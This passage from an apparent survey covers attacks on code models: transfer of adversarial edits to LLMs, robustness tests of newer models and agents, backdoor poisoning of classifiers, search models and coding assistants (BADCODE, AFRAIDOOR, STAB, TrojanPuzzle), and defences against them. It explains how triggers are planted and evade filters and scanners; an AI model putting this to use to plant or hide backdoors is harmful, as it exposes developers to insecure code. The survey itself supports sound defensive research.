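An attacker can avoid these problems by searching for adversarial examples on a different model. An adversarial example transfers if it was made for one model but also fools another. Transfer is plausible because models trained on similar code can learn similar shortcuts.

*Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attack made for one model also works on others. The researchers used the white-box attack of Srikant and colleagues, which could change up to five places in a program, against a 48-million-parameter model that predicted the names of Python functions. They then gave the altered functions to several large language models and asked each to choose the right name from a list of 500. Each model's success rate counts only functions it had named correctly before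 the edits.

| Model | Correct on unaltered functions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The small model under direct attack | 100% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 47.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude 2 | 59.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 21.0% |

The small model named 100% of the unaltered functions correctly because the test used only functions it could name. Another model, CodeLlama, named just 9% of them correctly, so its results mean little.

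Roughly one in five of GPT-4's correct answers became wrong, even though the attacker never queried GPT-4 while preparing the examples. But the study did not compare these edits with random edits of the same kind, so some of the failures may have come from the clutter of extra print statements and unused code rather than from anything specific the large models shared with the small one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they tried to defend them by changing the instructions. Showing GPT-4 some altered functions with their correct names reduced the attack's success rate from 21.0% to 14.6%. Telling it instead to remove unused code and print statements before answering reduced the rate to 16.6%. Letting GPT-4 write the defensive instruction itself, from examples of altered code and a description of the possible edits, worked best. The success rate fell to 3.9%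 for GPT-4, and from 29.5% to 6.1% for GPT-3.5.

The changed instruction, rather than the attack, may explain the 3.9% of errors left after the defence. With the same instruction, GPT-4 also got 5.0% of the unaltered functions wrong, although it had named all of them correctly before the change.

This defence requires the defender to know what kinds of edit to expect, or at least to have examples of them. The attacker in this study had also altered the functions before the defence existed. An attacker who knew about the instruction could look for edits that survive it.

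Letting a model decline to answer worked less well. GPT-3.5 declined on 83.2% of the altered functions, but also on 27.8% of the unaltered ones. GPT-4 never declined.

### Random edits and searched edits

A test with random edits measures average robustness, or how often a model stays right after a typical harmless change. This matters to a programmer whose colleagues prefer different names. A test with edits found by search tries to measure worst-case robustness, or whether the model stays right under *every* allowed change. Security depends on the worst case because an attacker needs only one edit that works.

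The two can be very far apart. Suppose a model fails on 2% of random edits, and suppose for simplicity that each edit to a program has the same independent 2% chance of fooling it. The chance that at least one of *n* edits works is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The attacker's chance of success is 18% with 10 edits, 51% with 35, and 87% with 100. This calculation assumes the attacker keeps trying edits without searching intelligently. MHM and ALERT should need fewer attempts because they build on edits that have already lowered the model's confidence.

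In practice, failures aren't independent. At the opposite extreme from independence, 2% of programs might fail under every edit and the other 98% under none. Testing random edits would again show a 2% failure rate, but searching for harmful edits wouldn't raise it. So an average failure rate of 2% is compatible with a worst-case rate anywhere from 2% to 100%.

### Tests of newer models

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested average robustness on *CRUXEval*, a benchmark in which a model reads a short Python function and predicts its output for a given input. They made two altered versions of each function. One replaced the names with common names from 50 popular Python projects, which were familiar but usually irrelevant. The other restructured the code, for example by swapping the two sides of a comparison, exchanging `for` and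 `while` loops, or adding code with no effect. They ran the functions to check that the output had not changed.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 98.37% | 95.79% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 93.88% | 87.92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 75.75% | 76.40% |

Gemini 3 Pro's performance barely changed under renaming, while GPT-5.2's fell by more than 20 percentage points under both kinds of edit. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model from the same company.

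GPT-5.2 may have memorised much of the benchmark rather than depended heavily on names. Almost any change to the original test lowered its score to between 75% and 80%. It scored 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues changed only the input, and 76.2% when they left the code and input alone but added instructions to keep track of types and errors. If it had memorised much of the benchmark, its original score of 99% overstated its ability. Spiess and colleagues don't settle the cause. They also used each service's default settings, and other settings might have given different results.

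The study also shows roughly how much failures cluster. GPT-5 Nano was right on 96.6% of the new inputs, but it got all ten right for only 82.8% of the functions. The second figure would have been about 71% if its errors had been independent, and close to 97% if they had all fallen on the same few functions. The study changed the programs' inputs rather than their text, but it shows that a model with high average accuracy can still fail at least once on many programs.

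Memorisation also matters in program repair, where a model has to fix a faulty function. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and four smaller open models using natural-looking edits, such as replacing a name with a synonym. On *Defects4J*, an old and widely used collection of Java bugs, every model did worse after the edits, by between 4 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 16 (Llama 3.1 8B).

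On *GitBug-Java*, which contains bugs from 2023, scores did not fall consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 68.1% to 68.4% and GPT-4o from 50.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 55.3% to 46.7%. These figures are based on 37, 17 and 15 bugs respectively, so a moderate effect could easily have been missed. But De Koning and colleagues also found that the open models' scores on *Defects4J* fell most on the code that was most predictable to those models, which is a common sign of memorisation. Some of what looks like fragile understanding may therefore be a failure to retrieve a memorised answer.

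Their method also slightly exaggerates the drops. They counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Some of those fixes were lucky, so models would fix somewhat fewer of these bugs in a second round of attempts even on unedited code.

The drop was much larger on some bugs than the average, and an attacker would look for those bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about 5 points on average on *Defects4J*, but it fixed one bug in all ten attempts before the edits and in none of the ten after them.

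*HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) reports much larger effects, but it tested only versions of PLBART and CodeT5, small models from the earlier generation. Renaming a single local variable more than halved the share of bugs that these models could fix in ten attempts, for example from 24.8% to 12.3% for one version of CodeT5. Renaming parameters made little difference. The full results show falls of over 50% only for local variables, although the abstract mentions falls that large under several kinds of edit.

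Coding agents are closer to how people use these models now. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 54 real software problems, each in its original project and in 20 edited versions of it. They tested Qwen 3.6-27B, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Each model ran in two agent programs, which run the model in a loop and give it tools, and on two benchmarks, for 16 combinations in total. To check that their 14 kinds of edit preserved function, they applied each one throughout three large projects and ran almost 43,000 tests. Every test gave the same result as before the edits.

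The agents solved fewer problems in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simpler agent program, and three problems accounted for about two-thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. On the same benchmark, Qwen lost 0.2 points in one agent program and 5.5 in the other. The edits also raised the agents' costs on one of the benchmarks by 4% to 23%, even when the agents succeeded.

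Some failures are specific to agents. The edits sometimes added unused code containing words from the problem description, and an agent that searched the project for those words could end up in the wrong part of the code. Agents also have defences that a classifier lacks. In one run, MiniMax's agent looked through the project's history, found the change that had introduced the strange code, and undid it before making its final edits.

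Mahmud and colleagues call their results lower bounds because they chose edits at random, without feedback from the agents. They did target the files that needed fixing, so the edits were somewhat better placed than purely random ones. A search guided by feedback would be expensive, since every query is a complete agent run, and agents often behave differently on identical runs. Both problems make agents harder to attack by trial and error, though an attacker could still prepare edits on a cheaper model and hope they also work on the target.

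### Functions that look familiar

Large models also make a more specific mistake that random edits would rarely expose. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, found that models often recognise a well-known function by its overall pattern and treat it as doing what such functions usually do, so they tend to miss slight deviations in a particular version.

Bernstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the output of short programs. The models were right 86.3% of the time when a program included an ordinary version of a familiar function, but only 16.7% of the time when that function had a small deviation. The deviation itself must therefore have caused most of the errors, rather than the complexity of the extra code.

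Replacing names with random text helped the models very little, which suggests that the models recognised the structure of the code. A defence against renaming would therefore be of little use here. Bernstein and colleagues found the deviations using GPT-4o and Python, but the same deviations also misled the other two models and still worked after translation into C, Rust and Go.

Warnings didn't help either. Bernstein and colleagues told the models about the problem, gave an example and asked them to check the logic carefully, but average accuracy stayed at 16.7%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better in a small exploratory test, where o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected most of the deviations. Still, one deviation reduced their average accuracy from 100% to 13%. Running a program would show what it does, but many automated reviews skip that step because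 it is slow and the code may be incomplete or unsafe to run.

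## How is a backdoor planted in a code classifier or search model, and can it be found?

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples in which a rare feature of the code, the trigger, always appears with the answer the attacker wants. The model learns this connection as it would any other, and poisoning 1% or 2% of the training data is often enough. With a well-chosen method, defenders can usually find a trigger that looks much the same in every poisoned example. Triggers that differ from program to program are generally harder to find, though studies disagree about how much harder.

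### What the model learns

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation, *t*, turns a program *c* into a slightly different program, *t*(*c*), for example by adding a line that never runs. The target operation, *r*, turns the correct answer *y* into the answer the attacker wants, *r*(*y*). The success rate of the backdoor in a model *F* is the probability, over the programs the model normally handles, that

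*F*(*t*(*c*)) = *r*(*y*).

A static target is the same answer every time, such as "safe" for any function that contains the trigger, while a dynamic target depends on the correct answer. For example, a summariser with a dynamic target might describe a function accurately but add a false assurance that it is safe.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker applies both operations to some ordinary examples and mixes the results into the training data. Training then minimises

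*L*(*θ*) = Σ *J*(*θ*, *c*, *y*) over the clean examples + Σ *J*(*θ*, *t*(*c*), *r*(*y*)) over the poisoned examples,

where *J* is the loss on one example, as before. The first sum is small if the model handles ordinary code well, and the second is small if the trigger produces the attacker's answer. One set of parameters can achieve both, provided the trigger is rare in ordinary code.

In a hypothetical example, a team trains a vulnerability detector on 1,000 functions, 50 of which an attacker has poisoned. The detector can use both whether the code looks safe and whether the trigger is present.

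| Training examples | Labelled "safe" | Labelled "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Looks safe, no trigger | 380 | 95 |
| Looks vulnerable, no trigger | 95 | 380 |
| Looks vulnerable, trigger present | 50 | 0 |

The look of the code predicts the label for 80% of the ordinary functions. The trigger predicts it every time.

A simple detector could compute a score *s* = *aq* + *bm* and give each function a probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) of being safe. Here *q* is 1 if the code looks safe and −1 if it looks vulnerable, *m* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and training sets the weights *a* and *b*. With *a* = 1.39, ordinary functions get a probability of 80% if they look safe and 20% if they look vulnerable, which matches the data. If *b* is 0, the poisoned functions also get 20%, and each has a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Raising *b* to 6 gives them a score of 4.61, a probability of 99%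 and a loss of 0.01. The average loss over all 1,000 functions then falls from 0.56 to 0.48.

This change has no effect on the other 950 functions, because *m* is 0 for all of them, so a test on ordinary code would give the same results with or without the backdoor. Changing *a* instead would improve the fit to the 50 poisoned functions but worsen it for the rest.

The shortcut is weaker if the trigger also occurs naturally. If ten ordinary functions labeled "vulnerable" had also contained it, the best probability for functions in the last row would have been 50 out of 60, or 83%.

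### Kinds of trigger

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used dead code, which never runs or has no effect. Here is a harmless illustration in the unsafe `read_report`:

```python
def read_report(filename):
    if False:
        print("report")
    path = (REPORTS / filename).resolve()
    return path.read_text()
```

They tested two kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is the same dead code in every poisoned example. A grammatical trigger is dead code generated at random from a small set of rules, so its wording varies. They expected the grammatical trigger to be harder to learn, but it worked almost as well as the fixed one. Dynamic targets were much harder to learn. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the success rate stayed below 70% for Java and below 20% for Python.

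Dead code is easy for a person to spot, so the BADCODE attack on search models, from *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), hides its trigger in names instead. The attacker picks a common query word, such as "file", and adds a short fragment to a function or variable name in code that matches queries with that word. A model trained on this code then ranks any code with the fragment higher when a query contains the word. Random fragments hardly worked. The attack needed fragments that already tended to appear more in code about the target word than in code about other common words.

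Sun and colleagues tested BADCODE on code that ranked about halfway down the search results. The attack lifted this code to 11% of the way down on average, but only 1.6% of it reached the top five. The attack was more useful for code already near the top. Of the code that started in 11th place, 78.8% reached the top ten and 40.1% reached the top five, compared with 64.9% and 20.8% for an earlier attack that used dead code.

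AFRAIDOOR, the attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), goes further by choosing new variable names for every program. The attacker first trains a small stand-in model on clean code, then runs the targeted renaming attack described earlier, using the stand-in's gradients to find names that push its output towards the target answer. The renamed programs, labelled with the target answer, become the poisoned examples. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker runs a new program through the same renaming procedure. The names differ each time, but all carry some hint of the target answer, which the victim's model learns to react to.

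This works best if the attacker's data resembles the victim's. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, tried to remove that dependence with an attack called STAB. They train the stand-in model by minimising its loss under the worst small change to its parameters:

minimise over *θ* the [ maximum of *J*(*θ* + *δ*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ* ].

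This training has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but it perturbs the model's parameters instead of the program. The result is a "flat" solution, where slightly different parameters would do almost as well. Chang and colleagues argue that names found on such a model reflect general patterns in code rather than quirks of one data set. STAB also chooses all the names in a program together, while AFRAIDOOR chooses them one at a time.

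When the attacker and victim used different data sets, STAB's success rate averaged about 85%, compared with 77.5% for AFRAIDOOR. The abstract claims an advantage of 12.4%, which is closer to the largest gaps than to the average gap.

The table compares the attacks. The AFRAIDOOR figures come from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which later tested the attack on a vulnerability detector and counted only functions whose correct label was not already the target. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right search result, and BLEU measures how closely a model's text matches a reference text.

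| Trigger | Model and task | Poisoning rate | Effect of the trigger | Score on clean code (without poisoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | LSTM, naming Java methods | 1% | 99.9% success | F1 37.3 (36.4) |
| Dead code from a grammar | LSTM, naming Java methods | 1% | 97.2% success | F1 36.8 (36.4) |
| BADCODE | CodeBERT and CodeT5, code search | 5% to 12% | Average position rises from 47% to 11% of the way down | MRR 0.923 (0.928) |
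| AFRAIDOOR | CodeBERT, detecting vulnerabilities | 2% | 96.1% success | Accuracy 61.7% (62.4%) |
| STAB | CodeT5, naming Python methods | 5% | 77% to 95% success, depending on the victim's data | BLEU 50.5 to 61.3 depending on the data (at most 1 point different) |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but in every case ordinary performance drops too little for a developer to notice.

People also struggle to spot triggers in names. In Yang, Xu and colleagues' study, three participants found all the examples with fixed dead code and 89% of those with grammatical dead code, but only 4% of those with AFRAIDOOR's names. They spent about two hours on the AFRAIDOOR examples, compared with 44 and 67 minutes on the others. Six computer science students did somewhat better against BADCODE, finding 32% to 40% of the poisoned examples. Both groups knew they were looking for poisoned code, whereas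 a developer assembling a large training set would not.

### Spectral signatures

A developer who suspects that a training set has been poisoned can train a model on it, look for examples that the model represents in an unusual way, delete them, and train again. Tran, Li and Madry introduced a popular method for doing this with images in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The method assumes that examples containing the trigger share a strong pattern in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer.

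Let *R*ᵢ be the representation of example *i*. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the average representation, *μ*, and subtract it from each example's: *z*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *μ*.
2. Find the direction in which the examples vary most. This is the vector *v* of length 1 that makes the sum of (*z*ᵢ · *v*)² as large as possible.
3. Give each example the score (*z*ᵢ · *v*)², the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
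4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the developer thinks are poisoned.

To see why poisoned examples should get high scores, suppose they make up a share *ε* of the data, and their average representation lies a distance *g* from the clean average. If each group has a variance of *σ*² along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole data set along that line is

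*σ*² + *ε*(1 − *ε*)*g*².

If *g* is large enough, the examples vary more along this line than in any other direction, so *v* points along it. The clean group is larger, so the overall average lies much closer to it, at a distance of *εg* from the clean average and (1 − *ε*)*g* from the poisoned one. With 5% poisoning, and ignoring the spread within each group, a clean example scores (0.05*g*)² and a poisoned one scores (0.95*g*)², which is 361 times as much.

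Here is the calculation for four clean examples and one poisoned example, with only two numbers in each representation. The average is (2, 2).

| Example | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Clean B | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Clean C | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Clean D | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Poisoned | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 32 |

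The points vary most along the diagonal, where their squared distances add up to 42, compared with 2 along the other diagonal, so *v* is (1, 1)/√2. For the poisoned example, *z* · *v* is (4 + 4)/√2 = 5.66, and its square is 32.

If the trigger had hardly changed the representation, and the poisoned example were at (1, 1), in the middle of the clean ones, the average would also be (1, 1). The poisoned example would then score 0, the lowest possible. AFRAIDOOR aims for something like this. The names it chooses move each program towards clean examples that have the target answer, and because the names vary, the poisoned programs don't form a separate cluster.

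The trigger can also be harder to detect when the poisoning rate is low. Poisoning adds 0.0475*g*² to the variance at a 5% rate, but only 0.0099*g*² at 1%. Ordinary differences between programs, such as their length, may then determine the main direction, and the trigger may show up only in a later one, such as the second or tenth. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the original method worked poorly on code, so they combined the top ten directions, scoring each example by its distance from the average across all ten.

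With a static target and 5% poisoning, this method removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned examples from the LSTM's training data, and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. At 1% poisoning, it missed nearly all the grammatical triggers in the Java data, and the attack still worked 97.6% of the time. For another model, code2seq, the method removed 96.0% of the examples with grammatical triggers, but the remaining 1,000 or so were enough for the attack to succeed 31.6% of the time.

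Yang, Xu and colleagues then tested the method on CodeBERT's representations. For models that summarise code, it found about 95% of the examples with either kind of dead code but only 1.4% of AFRAIDOOR's. For models that name methods, it found 89% of those with fixed dead code, 75% of those with grammatical dead code, and 30% of AFRAIDOOR's.

Other studies found that it struggled even with fixed dead code. On the same method-naming task, Chang and colleagues report that it caught 32% to 39% of these poisoned examples, depending on the data set. In one of Sun and colleagues' search experiments, it flagged 7.8% of the poisoned examples and 7.6% of the clean ones, no better than picking examples at random.

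### How much depends on the settings

Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers set up the method. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested 28 settings against each of nine attacks on models that summarise Python code, for 252 experiments. They varied the number of directions (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations, and the share of data they deleted. They then retrained the model and measured the attack's success rate on the triggered examples that the filter had missed.

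With 1% poisoning, the usual setting of ten directions already reduced the success rate to 0% for all three kinds of trigger. The results at higher rates were more mixed:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success after the usual setting | Success after the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed dead code | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
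| Dead code from a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The usual setting was therefore not the best in five of the nine cases. The paper counts six, but in one of them both settings stopped the attack completely. However, Le and colleagues picked the best setting for each attack after seeing the results, which a real defender could not do.

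They suggest using many directions if the poisoning rate is low and few if it is high. The evidence for using many directions at low rates is strong. At 1% poisoning, the attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions, and 97.8% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10% poisoning, using few directions helped by only 6 and 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Defenders also don't usually know the poisoning rate.

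AFRAIDOOR was the easiest of the three attacks to stop in these experiments. Le and colleagues suggest that a model needs more examples to learn a trigger that keeps changing, so the few poisoned examples that survive the filter may not be enough. Detection rates alone would not show this effect. But Yang, Xu and colleagues also retrained their models after filtering, and they still report the conflicting result that AFRAIDOOR's success rate stayed high while that of dead code dropped sharply.

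Most studies judge a filter by its recall, the share of poisoned examples it finds. Across all the experiments, recall correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well the filter stopped the attack, while the share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly (0.76). This makes sense because a filter with 90% recall leaves ten times as many poisoned examples at a 10% poisoning rate as at 1%.

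Le and colleagues also ran a small test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model. With 1% poisoning, using 50 directions instead of ten reduced the success rate from 25% to 12.5% for AFRAIDOOR and from 100% to 50% for grammatical dead code. The rate for fixed dead code stayed at 100%. These rates are probably based on very few examples, since they are all multiples of 12.5%.

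### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses the idea that different features of an input can lead a model to the same answer. A backdoored detector labels one function "safe" because of its code and another because of the trigger, so the two should produce different values in the model's last hidden layer, the final stage before the answer. The method reduces these values to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The developer then decides whether one of the groups looks poisoned.

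The method assumes that the trigger makes the biggest difference between examples with the same label. That may be true for a coloured square on a photograph, but programs with the same label vary in many other ways. Yang, Xu and colleagues found that the method separated poisoned from clean examples poorly for AFRAIDOOR and for both kinds of dead code. In one of Sun and colleagues' code search experiments, it failed even against a simple trigger, fixed dead code, flagging 32.8% of the poisoned examples and 35.5% of the clean ones. For BADCODE, the figures were 16.6% and 27.4%.

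### Filtering out unusual words

A trigger often looks out of place, and a language model can measure this. Perplexity is a number that is high when a language model considers a text unlikely. ONION, a defence first developed for English text, deletes each word in turn and calculates

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ,

where *p*₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and *p*ᵢ is its perplexity without word *i*. A large *f*ᵢ means that the text looks much more natural without the word, so the word may be a trigger. KillBadCode, a version designed for code, uses a simple model that predicts each word from the few before it. It looks for words whose removal makes code more natural, then deletes every training example that contains them.

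Both methods assume the trigger consists of a few unnatural words, and KillBadCode also benefits if the same words recur across examples. Chang and colleagues tested both on poisoned data for CodeT5. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each one caught in one of the three data sets, when the model's task was to name methods in code.

| Defence | Fixed dead code | Dead code from a grammar | AFRAIDOOR | STAB |
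|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 42.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 100% | 25.4% | 21.3% |

KillBadCode caught all the dead code, but judging from the published scores, about seven in ten of the examples it deleted were clean. A developer with plenty of data may find that loss acceptable. Retraining on the filtered data reduced the success rate of the dead-code attacks to zero, but STAB still succeeded 73.2% of the time on average.

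*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found a similar split for models that retrieve code to help another model write new code. KillBadCode caught every poisoned example from older attacks on two of the target words but failed to identify the triggers of the paper's new attack. None of the defences tested reliably detected any of the attacks when there were very few poisoned examples.

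A developer can also filter the inputs to a finished model. *CodePurify* (2024) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to look for likely triggers in an input, then replaces them with words that a language model suggests. According to the paper, an earlier input filter, OSeqL, was built for dead-code triggers and doesn't work on renamed variables.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who downloads a finished model may never see its training data. EliBadCode, the defence in Sun and colleagues' 2024 paper, searches the model itself for a trigger. It takes a few clean programs and, for each possible answer *y*, looks for a short sequence of words *w* that minimises the average of

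*J*(*θ*, *c* with *w* added to a name, *y*).

If the model has a backdoor, one answer should be much easier to produce in this way than the others. That answer is probably the attacker's target, and *w* approximates the trigger.

This is almost the same calculation as an adversarial renaming attack, so the search may find an ordinary adversarial name instead of the trigger. Sun and colleagues noticed that a real trigger works wherever it appears in a program, while an adversarial name works only in certain places. EliBadCode therefore searches at the position where hiding the existing name has the least effect on the model. In one example, this cut the search from 52 rounds to 25. EliBadCode also ignores words that could not legally form part of a name, which leaves about 16,000 of CodeBERT's 50,000. Once it has found a likely trigger, it retrains the last layer of the model to break the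 link between the trigger and the target answer.

The tests covered CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, with 2% of the training data poisoned. For vulnerability detection, EliBadCode reduced BADCODE's average success rate from 99.8% to 2.6%. Detection accuracy fell by about 1.2 percentage points, not the 0.01% stated in the abstract. ONION left the attack's success rate at about 89%. Ordinary retraining on the same amount of clean data left success rates above 90%, so the reconstructed trigger was essential.

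AFRAIDOOR was more resistant to the defence. It still succeeded about 10% of the time in vulnerability detection and 14% to 16% in recognising duplicates, probably because a single reconstructed trigger can't match names that change with every program. The defence also helped less with code search. Code with the trigger moved from about 10% of the way down the results to about 25%, still well above its original place near the middle.

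EliBadCode needs white-box access and some clean examples. It failed to find the trigger with fewer than 20 examples and worked best with 30, the most that the researchers' computer could handle. It also assumes that the trigger is no more than five words or word fragments long. Sun and colleagues tried to get around this limit with a trigger twice as long, but the attack's success rate in duplicate detection rose only from 6.3% to 9.2%. EliBadCode cut the success rate of a simple renaming attack in vulnerability detection to 2.9% on a one-billion-parameter version of StarCoder, the largest model they tested. They did not test AFRAIDOOR on that model.

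### Normalising the code

All these defences try to tell a trigger apart from ordinary code. Normalisation avoids the problem by rewriting every program in a standard form before the model receives it. The simplest version gives all variables and functions neutral names and deletes dead code:

```python
def f1(v1):
    v2 = (v3 / v1).resolve()
    return v2.read_text()
```

This assumes that the rewrite removes the trigger, but the developer doesn't need to know what the trigger is. If the rewrite replaces every name the attacker can choose, in both the training data and later inputs, it removes the triggers used by BADCODE, AFRAIDOOR and STAB.

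The model also loses useful information, as code2vec did without variable names. A search model would probably lose more, because names are often what connects a piece of code to an English query.

Deleting dead code is also difficult because no tool can recognise all of it, for the same reason that no procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, delete only the obvious cases. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give the example of code that runs only if the sine function returns an impossible value. Clang, a widely used compiler, did not recognise that this code could never run, even on its most thorough setting.

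Language models can do this rewriting more flexibly. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tested ten of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 100 poisoned programs from each attack. The models removed almost all triggers made of inserted code or names. But when the trigger was an unusual way of writing an ordinary operation, the best model disrupted it in only 48.2% of programs. That model had 14 billion parameters and did better than several larger ones, so a bigger model would not necessarily help.

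## Can poisoned training data make a coding assistant write insecure code?

Poisoned training data can make a coding assistant write insecure code, at least in the small and medium-sized models researchers have tested. In one set of experiments, 160 poisoned files among 80,000 were enough. Later attacks disguised the insecure code so that scanning tools missed it, and in a small lab study nearly every programmer accepted it. A scanner published in 2026 caught all the poisoned models in its main tests, but it looks only for weaknesses its user named in advance.

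A poisoned assistant, unlike a poisoned detector, writes flawed code for someone else, and the attack succeeds only if that person accepts the code. The suggested code therefore has to work in ordinary use. For example, `read_report` still works for ordinary file names without its folder check.

Poisoning an assistant is simpler in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to plant false labels. An assistant learns to predict what comes next in existing code, so the attacker only has to publish files in which insecure code follows a chosen trigger. However, the attacker usually can't edit the developer's files, so the trigger has to be something the developer is likely to write anyway.

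### Suggesting weak encryption

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) targeted moments when a programmer has to make a security decision. They wanted the assistant to recommend one of three insecure options: ECB, which encrypts identical blocks of data into identical output and so reveals patterns; an outdated version of the protocol that protects internet connections; or too few rounds of the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

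They tested two models. One was based on GPT-2 and had over 100 million parameters. The other was based on Pythia, a smaller system that Microsoft had used in its code editor. The training data came from 2,800 popular GitHub projects. For each insecure option, they added 800 files that contained it. For two of the options, they also added 800 files that used the same software module normally, so that the model's other suggestions would not get worse.

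The researchers also tried to attack one project at a time. Many projects have a distinctive feature near the top of most files, such as the author's name or the name of a core module. The attacker puts this feature in files that use the insecure option, and adds other files that use a secure option without the feature. The attack on GPT-2 used 3,000 files of each kind.

The table shows how often GPT-2 suggested the insecure option first in files where Schuster and colleagues had inserted a line that required a choice.

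| Bad option | Before the attack | Attack on all projects | Attack on one project: files in that project | Attack on one project: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 0% | 100% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| Outdated protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 37.7% | 25.4% |

Attacks aimed at single projects made the insecure option appear more often in the chosen project, but it also appeared in about a quarter of other files. Targeting was much more precise when the attacker could train the finished model directly instead of poisoning its training data. ECB was then the first suggestion in 73.6% of the chosen projects' files and 0.3% of others. Results for Pythia were less consistent. Poisoned data never made ECB Pythia's first suggestion, but an attack that promoted the outdated protocol in single projects took effect in 96.7% of their files and 11.7% of others.

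Poisoning hardly changed general accuracy. The poisoned versions of GPT-2 had the right answer among their top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two filters described earlier, did badly here even though Schuster and colleagues gave them some of the attacker's own files to learn from. When the attack trained GPT-2 to suggest ECB everywhere, spectral signatures flagged 80% of the poisoned examples but also 83% of the clean ones. Fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that are mostly inactive on clean data and then trains the rest on more clean data, worked better. Before fine-pruning, GPT-2 suggested ECB first in every file. Afterward it did so in none, although ECB stayed among its top five suggestions in 93.6% of files. Fine-pruning also lowered top-five accuracy by about 2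 percentage points for GPT-2 and 7 for Pythia.

A more basic weakness of the attack is that the insecure code is visible in the training data. Many developers already use static analysers, which search code for known flaws without running it, and could delete any file the analysers flag.

### Keeping the insecure code out of sight

*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced two attacks that evade static analysis. The first, Covert, puts the whole poisoned file inside a comment or a docstring, a block of text that documents a Python function. Static analysers generally skip such text, but a language model still trains on it. A defender could still find the insecure code by searching the whole file, including comments.

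TrojanPuzzle, the second attack, never includes the full insecure code in its poisoned examples. An attacker who wanted a model to write "feed cat" without putting that phrase in the training data could supply examples such as "saw piano, feed piano" and "saw cloud, feed cloud". A model that learned to copy the word would write "feed cat" when its input contained "saw cat". TrojanPuzzle does the same with one word of the insecure code. It relies on the developer's file having an ordinary line near the top that contains the missing word. For one of the weaknesses tested, 98% of the relevant files had such a line.

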